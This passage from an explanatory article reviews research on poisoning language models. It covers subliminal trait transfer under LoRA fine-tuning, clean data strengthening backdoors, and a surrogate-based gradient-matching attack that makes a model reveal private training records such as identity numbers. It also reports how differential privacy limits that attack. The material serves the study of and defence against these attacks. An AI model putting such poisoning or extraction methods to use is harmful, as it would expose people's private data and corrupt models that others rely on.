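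The original effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In their tests on open models, the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but 12.9% of the time without one. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

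These results may not explain all of the original findings. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most reliably in OpenAI models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, and OpenAI does not disclose the service's fine-tuning method.

Clarke and colleagues later found that clean examples can strengthen subliminal learning too. They told a teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time. They trained all their language models with LoRA, so the result doesn't resolve Nief and colleagues' objection. Clarke and colleagues also found that clean data strengthened a backdoor in a small digit classifier whose weights they trained in full, but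 that backdoor came from openly mislabelled images.

### Extracting records the attacker has never seen

An attacker may want to learn something from private fine-tuning data rather than change the model's behaviour. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) showed that poison can make a model reveal a record the attacker has never seen, such as a person's identity number. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the format of the records, can add examples to the training data, and has a surrogate model with the same architecture as the victim's.

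The attacker submits decoys that copy the form of the target record but contain random values. Training on text normally makes a model more likely to repeat it. The attacker reverses this effect by adding text, chosen by gradient matching on the surrogate, so that training on the decoys makes their values less likely in the original context. The victim's own training still makes the true value more likely, so it stands out from all similar values and the model memorises it.

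Al Mamun and colleagues targeted 100 secrets at a time in nine language models. Without poison, the models gave at most one of the 100 secrets a probability above 50%. With poison, the six smaller models gave 54% to 76% of the secrets a probability that high, and the three Llama models 98% to 100%. The paper's introduction gives a lower maximum of 86% for the attack.

The experiments don't vary the attacker's knowledge of the format or the choice of surrogate, so they don't show how much success depends on each. The attack's design gives some indication, because the decoys have to raise the loss in the context where the real record appears. In the paper's example, the decoys repeat the whole sentence around the secret, including the person's name, which requires knowing more than the format. Decoys with different wording would probably affect a context that the victim's data never uses, much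 as the STL-10 airplanes were too far from the CIFAR-10 ones to expose them. Standard forms make the attack easier because the text around the secret is predictable.

The surrogate matters because the added text has to produce the right gradients in a model the attacker can't see. Even when the surrogate has the correct architecture, the attack is weaker than direct control of training. When Al Mamun and colleagues controlled training directly, and so needed no surrogate, GPT-2 Small gave all 100 secrets a probability above 50%, compared with 57 when they could only add data. A surrogate with the wrong architecture would probably widen this gap, since image poison made by gradient matching often worked less well on architectures other than the surrogate's. If the victim fine-tunes a public model, the attacker can use that same model as the surrogate.

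The attacker can't make up for poor knowledge by sending more decoys, although the SpamBayes attacker did so with extra words. In a test on one secret, 500 or 1,000 decoys worked worse than 100 because they raised the loss around the secret too much.

Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any single record, stopped the model from producing the secret. Al Mamun and colleagues then tried to recover it by comparing the model's loss on many candidate values. The true value ranked first only when the noise was so low that their calculation gives no finite privacy guarantee. At the strongest setting they tested, it was among the top 100 candidates but not the top 50.
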